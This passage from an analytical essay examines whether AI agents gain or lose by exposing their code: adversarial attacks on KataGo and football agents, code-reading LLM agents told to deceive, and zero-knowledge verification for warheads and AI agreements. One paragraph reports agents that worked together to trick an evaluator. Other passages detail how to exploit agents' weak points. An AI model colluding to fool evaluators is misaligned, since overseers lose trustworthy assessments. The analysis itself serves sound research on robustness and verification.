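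A repair for one variation doesn't carry over to the next. A person can teach a beginner to avoid the ring, but KataGo seems to have learned each version of it separately. Unlike B in the ten-site example, KataGo's developer has no complete list of places to check. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers currently have the advantage, although they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

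The result for the vision transformer also matters for partial opacity. Its network is very different from KataGo's, but both programs learned by playing against themselves. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this training method causes the flaw, since an agent that only plays itself has little reason to explore strange positions. If so, an attacker could guess where a program is weak just from knowing how its developers trained it. Duclaux and colleagues mention a case of partial transparency in which agents know only that they share a base model or a developer, and even that knowledge could help an attacker.

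All these results date from 2022 to 2024, and the win rates may not hold for later versions of KataGo. Researchers have since studied settings with more than two parties. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that attacks of this type do not need access to the victim's observations, actions or rewards.

### What a view of the internals adds

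The Go experiments do not show how much more an attacker could do if it saw inside its target. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, tested this with a football video game in which each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 target agents for 50 million time steps each, and then trained four kinds of attacker against them:

- The control saw only the pitch.
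- Another kind also saw how likely the target was to choose each action, and the target's estimate of how well it was doing.
- Another saw the activations in the last layer of the target's network, which are the intermediate results from which the target computes its actions.
- The last kind saw all of this.

The attackers that saw the activations learned fastest. After 5 million steps they did as well as the control did after 50 million, and they were still ahead at the end of training. Attackers that saw only the action probabilities and the estimate also beat the control, but by less.

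The benefit was smaller when attackers tried to make GPT-2, an early language model, produce toxic text. Attackers that could read the model's activations learned faster than those that could not, but by the end of training the two groups did about equally well. Both experiments are from 2022 and used networks that are tiny by today's standards, so the tenfold saving may not apply to current systems.

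If it did, inspection would let an attacker do the same harm with a tenth of the resources, as in the earlier example. But inspection reduces only the resources needed to prepare the attack. Suppose an attack does 100 units of damage and uses up 50 units of the attacker's own resources.

| What the attack costs | λ needed without internals | λ needed with internals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in training | 0.5 | 0.05 |
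| 5 in training, 45 in retaliation and lost trade | 0.5 | 0.455 |

In the second row, hiding the internals would deter almost nobody. Reusing an attack can also save as much as seeing the internals. An attacker that spends 50 on training and then does 100 in damage to each of ten identical targets needs a λ of only 0.05, even if it never sees their internals.

The football result counts against the idea that neural networks are too opaque for inspection to matter much. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that one agent cannot usefully take another's weights as input, because they are a huge, unstructured list of numbers. The football attackers received something much smaller, a snapshot of activations at each moment. They did not have to understand it, because they learned through training to use whatever in it helped them win.

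Checking a promise is harder, because the inspector has to know what the agent would do in situations that have not come up yet. Access to a network's internals may therefore help attackers sooner than it helps anyone trying to verify a commitment. Casper and colleagues expect internals to be useful to cooperative partners too, but their experiments tested only attacks.

### Language models that read each other's programs

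Lin and colleagues write policies as ordinary source code. A language model reads the opponent's program, writes the best reply it can, and revises the reply after trial games and software tests. Lin and colleagues report that this works in several simple coordination games and in a foraging task that players have to solve together. A good reply in such games helps both sides, but the same method could produce an exploitative reply in a game that rewards exploitation.

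Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used two games in which a player can gain by exploiting the other: a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of that player's colour. Kimi K2, a language model with public weights, wrote the programs for both sides. They played ten matches, and after each one both players could read the program the other had just used and write a new one. Each program also received the other's current code as it ran.

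The researchers gave the model one of three instructions: to maximise its score, to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, or to maximise it using deception where that helped. Another language model, GPT-4o, then judged what each new program was designed to do.

Agents with the cooperative instruction mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program and rarely tried to exploit it. Agents with the deceptive instruction attempted exploitation the most, and only they often wrote code mainly to mislead a reader. They still did not score much higher than their opponents. Cooperative agents lost a moderate amount to both other types, and every type did best when paired with a cooperative agent.

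Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which type would spread if higher-scoring types became more common. In the Coin Game, plain score-maximisers took over from any starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. Readable code therefore did not guarantee cooperation. They also mention an experiment by Hutter (2020) in which mutually transparent learning agents failed to settle on cooperation.

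It is hard to tell how much of this depended on reading code, because the main comparisons were between different instructions rather than between open and closed code. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match, and much less afterwards. Agents still adapted, since GPT-4o classed only 9.9% of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But by then they had also seen the results of earlier matches, and in the prisoner's dilemma they moved towards simple programs that responded to the opponent's past moves.

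### Strategies written in plain English

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each player submits a short description of its strategy instead of code. One player, the dictator, reads the other's description and either splits 60 points equally or keeps them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both descriptions and decides what the dictator's strategy would do. Glass entered nine strategies, and each played dictator against all nine, including a copy of itself.

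The dictators shared in 55 of the 81 cases. The table covers four of the strategies. The scores follow from Glass's formula, in which each extra point is worth less than the one before.

| Strategy | Recipients it shared with | Dictators that shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror: share with anyone who would share with you | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Coalition: share only with cooperators that do not reward exploiters | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
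| Generous: always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish: never share | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Generous will share with a dictator that has just robbed it, and anyone can see this weak point from its policy alone. Four of the nine strategies kept everything when they met it. But Selfish was just as readable and did worse, because only Generous shared with it. These results depend on which strategies Glass entered, and Selfish would have done better in a pool with more strategies like Generous.

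Another strategy, Chivalry, treats each recipient the way that recipient would treat Generous, so it refuses to share with anyone who would rob Generous. On Glass's scale, a dictator gains 0.68 by robbing Generous and loses 3.43 if Chivalry refuses to share with it. Robbing generous players therefore benefits the dictator only if they outnumber players like Chivalry by more than five to one. Spite weakens this protection. If the dictator also gives its victim's loss a weight of λ = 0.5, the threshold falls to about 1.6 to one, and at λ = 1 it falls to one to one.

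Reading an opponent's strategy has not always been useful. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code and the top three ignored it and played at random. Current language models read code far better than those programs did, so we can infer little about them from the old result. Language models can still misread a strategy, and Glass calculates that a player who loses a share by being misread loses about five times as much as one who shares once by mistake. Players in this game therefore have a strong reason to make their intentions clear, even though exploiters can read them too.

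### What hiding the code would protect

Attackers have done well without any view of their target's internals. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), attackers that treated their victims as black boxes reliably beat simulated robots after less than 3% of the training steps the victims had needed. The control in the football experiment also found ways to win, but more slowly. Hiding an unchanging agent's code is likely to delay rivals more than it stops them if they can play against the agent as often as they like.

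Ordinary play is much less likely to expose a flaw than a dedicated attack. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw before they did. Unlike ordinary players, their attackers only searched for ways to beat KataGo, over a huge number of games against a copy that never learned from its losses. An owner who wants to keep a flaw hidden should therefore worry at least as much about who can run copies as about who can read the code. Limiting the number of trial games would help, and so might changing the agent while an attacker is still learning, a defence Tseng and colleagues suggest. The owner can do neither once a rival has a complete copy.

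Few experiments compare learning an opponent's strategy through play with being told it. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tests how language models respond when they know a programmed opponent's strategy, but not whether they could work out that strategy over repeated games.

Hiding the code also prevents friendly inspectors from using it to find flaws before attackers do. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo's developer records of their games to use in training. Casper and colleagues argue that attacks using a system's internals mainly help defenders, since developers can normally see those internals and outsiders cannot. But under mutual inspection, rivals could see them too.

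Across the nine rounds in Tseng and colleagues' Go study, finding a flaw from outside took 18 times as much computing as repairing it. If access to internals gave the same tenfold saving as in football, finding a flaw would take only 1.8 times as much computing as the repair. Nobody has tested whether that saving applies to Go.

| Who can see the internals | Developer's cost to find and repair a flaw | Rival's cost to find it |
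|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | 2.8 | 18 |
| Both | 2.8 | 1.8 |

A developer with sole access to its system's internals can repair six flaws with fewer resources than a rival needs to find one. If the rival also has access, it gains the advantage, because it needs only one flaw that the developer has missed. The best argument for delaying the rival's access is probably that the developer could inspect its system first, but this head start may not be enough. Casper and colleagues trained a simulated running robot against attackers that could see its internals, and it became no more robust than one trained against ordinary attackers.

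### Training to win and training to harm

In Go, one side's gain is the other's loss, so an attacker that wants to win and one that wants its opponent to lose will choose the same moves. Spite changes only how much the attacker is willing to spend on preparation. With λ = 1, a win is worth twice as much to a spiteful attacker as to a selfish one, so the spiteful attacker would pay for twice as much training. The attackers in the football experiment had almost the same incentives as those in Go, because their reward was roughly the negative of their target's. These results therefore show quite well what weaknesses a spiteful agent could find if it looked, although the researchers set the goal and paid for the training.

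Wang and colleagues' attackers needed only to win, by any margin. Where interests are not exactly opposed, a spiteful attacker would instead look for the flaw that does the most damage. Nobody knows whether a language model that aimed to lower an opponent's score, even at a loss to its own, would find ways in the code it read to do so while losing little.

An attacker's own losses may also deter programs less than they deter people. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some of the agents ended their own runs to get information for the others. They seem to have done this for a shared goal and not out of spite, but an attacker that consists of many copies may give little weight to losing one. If so, even a copy with a very small λ could carry out an attack that destroys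 it.

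## Proving one fact without revealing the rest

An owner who hides an agent's code from attackers also hides it from anyone who wants to check what the agent has promised. A zero-knowledge proof might solve this problem, because it convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers developed these proofs for mathematical statements. Physicists have since built versions that compare objects, and economists have worked out how to use zero-knowledge proofs to commit to secret rules.

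### Two bags of marbles

Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to convince Bob that her two bags hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
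2. Bob chooses nine of the pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in both buckets and accepts the proof if the totals are equal.

Suppose the bags really hold 30 and 40 marbles. Alice could prepare one pair of buckets that differ by ten, but Bob leaves that pair until last only one time in ten. If they repeat the procedure three times, she gets away with it one time in 1,000.

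Bob learns almost nothing about the bags, because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the last two buckets. If Alice picks her starting numbers from 1 to a million and a bag holds at most 100 marbles, Bob can learn something about the bags from his total only about one time in 10,000, when it falls very close to either end of the range.

### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

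Past treaties between the United States and Russia focused on missiles and bombers rather than the warheads they carry. Under a treaty to dismantle warheads, foreign inspectors would need a way to tell a real warhead from a dummy without seeing its design.

One option is an information barrier, a machine that measures the warhead in detail but shows the inspectors only a green or red light. The owner has to be sure the machine leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure the owner hasn't rigged it. The machine could also check just a few agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but then the owner would know exactly which fakes would pass.

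In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston propose equipment that never records the secret at all. The inspectors first obtain a reference warhead they trust, for example by picking one at random from the missiles on duty. They then compare other warheads with it by sending neutrons through each one. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, give the steps:

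1. The two sides agree on how many neutrons each detector should count when nothing is in the beam, say 1,200.
2. In private, the owner preloads each detector with the number of counts that the reference warhead would block at that position.
3. The inspectors choose an angle and a beam energy, and then decide at random which set of detectors to use with which warhead.
4. Each detector adds the neutrons that get through to its preload, and the inspectors read the totals.

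If a warhead matches the reference, every detector counts about 1,200, just as it would with no warhead there. Even the random noise in the counts is the same. The invented figures below show what happens with a dummy that blocks too little at one position.

| Position | Preload | Through a real warhead | Total | Through the dummy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 700 | 1,200 | 700 | 1,200 |
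| 2 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 550 | 650 | 1,200 | 650 | 1,200 |

The owner could prepare a separate preload to match the dummy, with 600 at position 2, but the inspectors might use it with the reference warhead instead. With one reference and one dummy, this trick works half the time in a single round and only about 3% of the time over five rounds. Philippe and colleagues calculate that if a mismatched pair passes by chance 10% of the time, an owner who presents nine dummies with the reference would escape detection in a single test 19% of the time.

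They tested the method on blocks of aluminium and steel. Their detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there are no electronics to tamper with. The counts were even for an identical arrangement of blocks and clearly uneven for three altered ones. The result was less clear for a fourth altered arrangement, with aluminium in place of one steel cube, because counts that uneven would occur by chance 1.3% of the time.

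The method keeps the design secret only if the owner follows the protocol. Uneven counts reveal part of the preload, and therefore part of the design. This discourages cheating, but honest mistakes leak information too. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review at Sandia National Laboratories by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, points out that if the beam failed to switch on, the inspectors would see the entire preload. Small errors can also add up. If a slight misalignment adds 12 counts at one position, nobody would notice in a single test, where the noise is about 35 counts. But over 100 tests, the extra counts would total 1,200 and the noise only about 350, so the inspectors could detect the difference.

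Fast neutrons are also poor at distinguishing isotopes, the variants of an element, so an owner might get away with substituting lower-grade plutonium. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a method that uses slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. The owner places a filter of secret composition in the beam, so the inspectors see only the combined effect of the filter and the warhead. In a test with molybdenum and tungsten standing in for two isotopes of plutonium, the method exposed wrong mixtures after measuring each object for about five minutes. A block of the wrong shape passed when the beam hit it head-on but failed when the researchers turned it by 45 or 90 degrees. The owner must supply a new filter for each angle, because the inspectors could otherwise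 compare the results and learn about the warhead's shape. According to the paper's supplement, the experiment tested whether the method catches fakes, but not whether it keeps the warhead's design secret.

For the latest test, described in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a device that counts neutrons only within two agreed energy ranges and discards the rest of the signal before anything can record it. The device has about 500 ordinary electronic components, and the raw signal passes through only 15 of them, whereas a digital version would contain millions of parts too small to X-ray. It distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium from plates of depleted uranium. Kowitt and colleagues do not settle how to certify the parts, the detector and the neutron source, and they accept that someone could still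 swap a component during manufacture or shipping.

### Committing to a secret price

*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to mechanisms, which are rules that turn people's choices into outcomes, such as the rules of an auction. A seller normally commits to a mechanism by publishing it, but this can reveal secrets such as the seller's costs. The seller could instead entrust it to a third party, but that party could leak it. Goethe left the secret minimum price for a poem with his lawyer, who told the publisher.

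Their simplest example is a seller who commits to a hidden price. The following version uses tiny numbers. Suppose the price is 5, which is 101 in binary. The seller picks a secret exponent for each digit and calculates a power of 3 if the digit is 1, or a power of 2 if it is 0. She then divides by 23 and keeps only the remainder. With exponents 4, 7 and 2, this gives:

- 3<sup>4</sup> = 81, which leaves 12
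- 2<sup>7</sup> = 128, which leaves 13
- 3<sup>2</sup> = 9, which leaves 9

She sends the buyer 12, 13 and 9. The buyer can't tell which digits they stand for, because each could have come from either base. For example, 2<sup>10</sup> also leaves 12.

To change the price later, the seller would need an exponent for the other base. She could easily find one here, but the real scheme replaces 23 with an enormous prime and draws the two bases at random. Finding that exponent would then take more computing power than anyone is thought to have.

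If the buyer offers 4, or 100 in binary, the seller has to show that her price is higher. She proves that the first digit is 1 and that at least one of the other two is also 1. She does this by proving that she knows the right exponents, without revealing them. The buyer learns only that the price is above 4.

Canetti and colleagues prove that a designer can do the same with any mechanism and prove any property of it that players want to check. The guarantees depend on certain mathematical problems being as hard as cryptographers believe, and allow a tiny chance of failure. They also don't cover what people can work out from the outcome. In one family of mechanisms, a single outcome and the players' reports are enough to recover every hidden weight in the rules.

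### What "I will not attack first" would prove

An agent's policy is also a set of rules. An earlier version of Canetti and colleagues' paper covered players who commit to hidden strategies in games with several moves and prove only certain properties of them. A could use this approach to commit to its policy and prove the following statement to B:

*For every history in which B has not attacked, the policy does not choose an attack.*

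With each move, A would also prove that the move came from the committed policy. B would not need to see A's code or know its λ.

It is hard to say exactly what counts as an attack. Canetti and colleagues note this problem in many possible uses of zero-knowledge proofs, where it is unclear which formal statement to prove. A and B would need a list of forbidden actions, and a spiteful A could look for harm that isn't on it. For example, few lists would include bidding up the price a rival pays in an auction.

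If A's policy is a large neural network, proving anything about every possible history may be impractical. A could instead pass the network's choices through a short filter that blocks every action on the list unless the record shows that B has attacked. The statement would then be true whatever the network chose, so A would only have to prove that it takes only actions the filter has allowed.

The promise also doesn't cover what A will do after an attack. A might answer a minor or accidental intrusion with the most destructive strike it can make. B should therefore ask A to prove a limit on its retaliation too.

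Even a perfect proof doesn't physically stop A from breaking its commitment. It only ensures that B will find out, which is little use if the attack destroys B. The proof is most useful when A needs someone else's cooperation to act. For example, a bank could refuse any transfer that arrives without a valid proof.

An agent that makes this promise alone may also weaken its position. In the earlier first-strike example, the prize was worth 100, war cost each side 10, and each side won 57% of the time if it struck first. B could expect 47 from striking first, so it would not settle for less. Once B has proved that it won't strike first, it can expect only 33 if A attacks, and A can demand up to 67 instead of 53. B should therefore make its promise conditional on A's, as with conditional disclosure.

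### Checking agreements about AI

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any AI training run above a certain amount of computation. Large data centres are easy to see, and their operators could keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. In a more advanced version, the chips themselves would prove how an operator had used them without revealing the training method. With a method like Canetti and colleagues', the operator could commit to its usage figures and prove only that no undeclared run exceeded the limit.

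Little of the technology for proving one fact without revealing the rest exists yet. Daley cites recent work that measures and reduces leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that monitoring could protect secrets from a hostile state. Trusted execution environments can already prove which program a machine is running, but their security is imperfect.

Narrow records can still be revealing. According to Daley, a series of usage reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the reports and learn more from them later with better tools. He therefore wants owners to be able to check what a monitoring system has collected, kept and passed on.

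He also warns of a vicious circle, in which fear of spying leads a state to share less, and the resulting doubt leads its rival to demand more. No proof can determine how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements.

### Whether silence gives the secret away

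Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981 that people who can selectively prove good news may end up revealing everything. Suppose B's army has a strength from 1 to 10, and B can prove its strength for free. If B's strength is 10, it will prove this to avoid looking average. A then knows that a silent B has a strength of at most 9, so a B with a strength of 9 will prove it too. This continues until only a B with a strength of 1 has nothing to gain from proving its strength, and A can work out that strength from its silence.

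This unraveling depends on several conditions, which *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) reviews. A must know that B has the evidence, B must be able to disclose it with little effort or expense, and A must draw the right conclusion from silence. Any group that stays silent must also include someone who would do better by revealing everything. Ali and colleagues study cases where this last condition fails. For example, if a buyer reveals exactly how much she would pay, the seller charges her that amount. In such cases, they find that anything from full disclosure to none can be an equilibrium.

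The location of a weak point is a secret of this kind, because no B gains by revealing it, but B may be unable to hide that it has one. In the ten-site example, A loses 1 by striking blind and does 1.9 in damage on average, or 1 if B has repaired its weak point. If half of all Bs have made the repair but none can prove it, A expects a blind strike to do 1.45 in damage, so it strikes only if λ is above 0.69. If repaired Bs can prove it, A will conclude that any silent B has a weak point and will strike that B blind if λ is above 0.53. Unraveling therefore exposes the silent B to attackers with λ between 0.53 and 0.69. Attackers with a lower λ still leave it alone, because they don't know which site to strike.

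Unraveling can also stop early if A has only a few possible responses. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, give the example of a buyer who will pay for a premium bundle if she expects the product's quality to be at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all quality levels are equally common, products above 0.5 have an average quality of 0.75, so a seller who profits only from the bundle can sell it by proving just that the quality is above 0.5. Full disclosure is also a possible outcome. A similarly chooses only between striking and holding back. If λ is 0.3, A strikes only where it expects to do more than about 3.3 in damage. If a strike on B's weakest site would do 2 in damage, B needs to prove only that the damage would be below this limit.

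The best defence is for both sides to agree in advance on which facts everyone will prove and to forbid anyone from proving more. Nobody could then infer anything from an agent's silence about the rest. The rule will need enforcement, since agents with other favourable facts to show will be tempted to break it.

### When the proven fact points to the weak point

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement being proved. If B proves separately that each of nine sites would lose at most 1, A will know that the tenth is the weak point. B should instead prove that at least nine of its ten sites would lose at most 1. That statement is true wherever the weak point is, and B can prove it much as the seller proved that at least one of two hidden digits was 1.

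Statements that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. If B later proves to another inspector that sites 1 to 5 are sound, A has only five sites left to consider and will strike at a lower λ. Warhead inspections raise a similar problem. In *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) present a method for reconstructing an object from many X-ray measurements, each of which gives inspectors a single number. Their model assumes a symmetrical object and leaves out the secret foil that would hide a real warhead's contents. The result therefore shows why the foil matters if inspectors can measure from many angles, but the full scheme may still be secure.

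B can reduce this danger by choosing statements that would be true wherever its weak point was, and by limiting how many it proves. The limit should apply to the total across all inspectors, since they may share what they learn. These measures don't help if the agreement requires B to reveal the weak point's location, as when inspectors need a list of military bases.

### When the proof covers the wrong system

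All the warheads in a test could match one another and still be fakes. Marleau and colleagues point out that every item might be equivalent to an empty container. Inspectors therefore need a reference warhead from a source they trust, and they have to keep track of it between inspections.

A software agent raises the same problem. Agent A can prove that each of its official moves came from the committed policy, but it might run another agent that has made no commitments. Daley describes similar gaps in agreements on computing power. A state could use a hidden data centre, split a training run between several firms, or develop algorithms that achieve more within the limit.

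Random checks work best against large-scale cheating. Suppose A has 100 machines and five of them run a different policy. Inspecting ten machines at random will find at least one of the five about 42% of the time. If only one machine does, the chance is 10%. A single uncommitted copy of an agent may be enough to exploit a weak point, whereas one hidden warhead makes little difference between states that have thousands.

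It is safer to check the proof at the point where an action takes effect. B's systems could refuse any request without a valid proof, whichever copy of A sent it. This would not stop attacks that need no permission, such as a missile strike or exploiting a bug in the proof-checking software.

### When true statements mislead a cautious opponent

B can also mislead A by choosing which true facts to prove. In *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, Artemov and Prud'homme (2026) study the case where A does not try to predict B and chooses the move whose worst outcome is least bad. In their example, A goes left or right, and B then picks one of two outcomes. Going left gives A either 0 or 2, and going right gives it either 1 or 3. A goes right, because the worst it can get there is 1 rather than 0. B then picks the outcome that gives A 3 and B 2.

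Now suppose B first proves that if A goes left, B will pick the outcome that gives A 2. This makes the worst case on the left better than the worst case on the right, so A goes left. B gets 3 instead of 2, while A gets 2 instead of 3. B has told the truth but has not revealed what it would do on the right. A spiteful B has even more reason to do this, because it also enjoys A's loss.

Artemov and Prud'homme prove that if each side makes *n* moves with two options each, B needs at most *n* disclosures to bring about any outcome it can induce. With ten moves each, ten disclosures are enough, even though there are more than a million possible outcomes.

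But B can't induce every outcome. At each of A's turns, the path B reveals must guarantee A more than any alternative. In one example with 16 outcomes, only four meet this condition. A therefore never ends up with less than it could have guaranteed itself at the start. In the left-or-right example, this minimum was 1 and A got 2.

The trick fails if A can predict B. A would then know that going left leads to 2 and going right leads to 3, so A would learn nothing new from B's disclosure. A can also protect itself by asking what B would do on the right. In the warhead protocol, the inspectors choose the angle and the pairing of detectors, which stops the owner from showing them only a favourable view.

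But a spiteful A could use its questions to search for B's weak point. The two sides could instead agree on a short list of questions, check that the answers would be safe to reveal even together, and then let A choose from the list.
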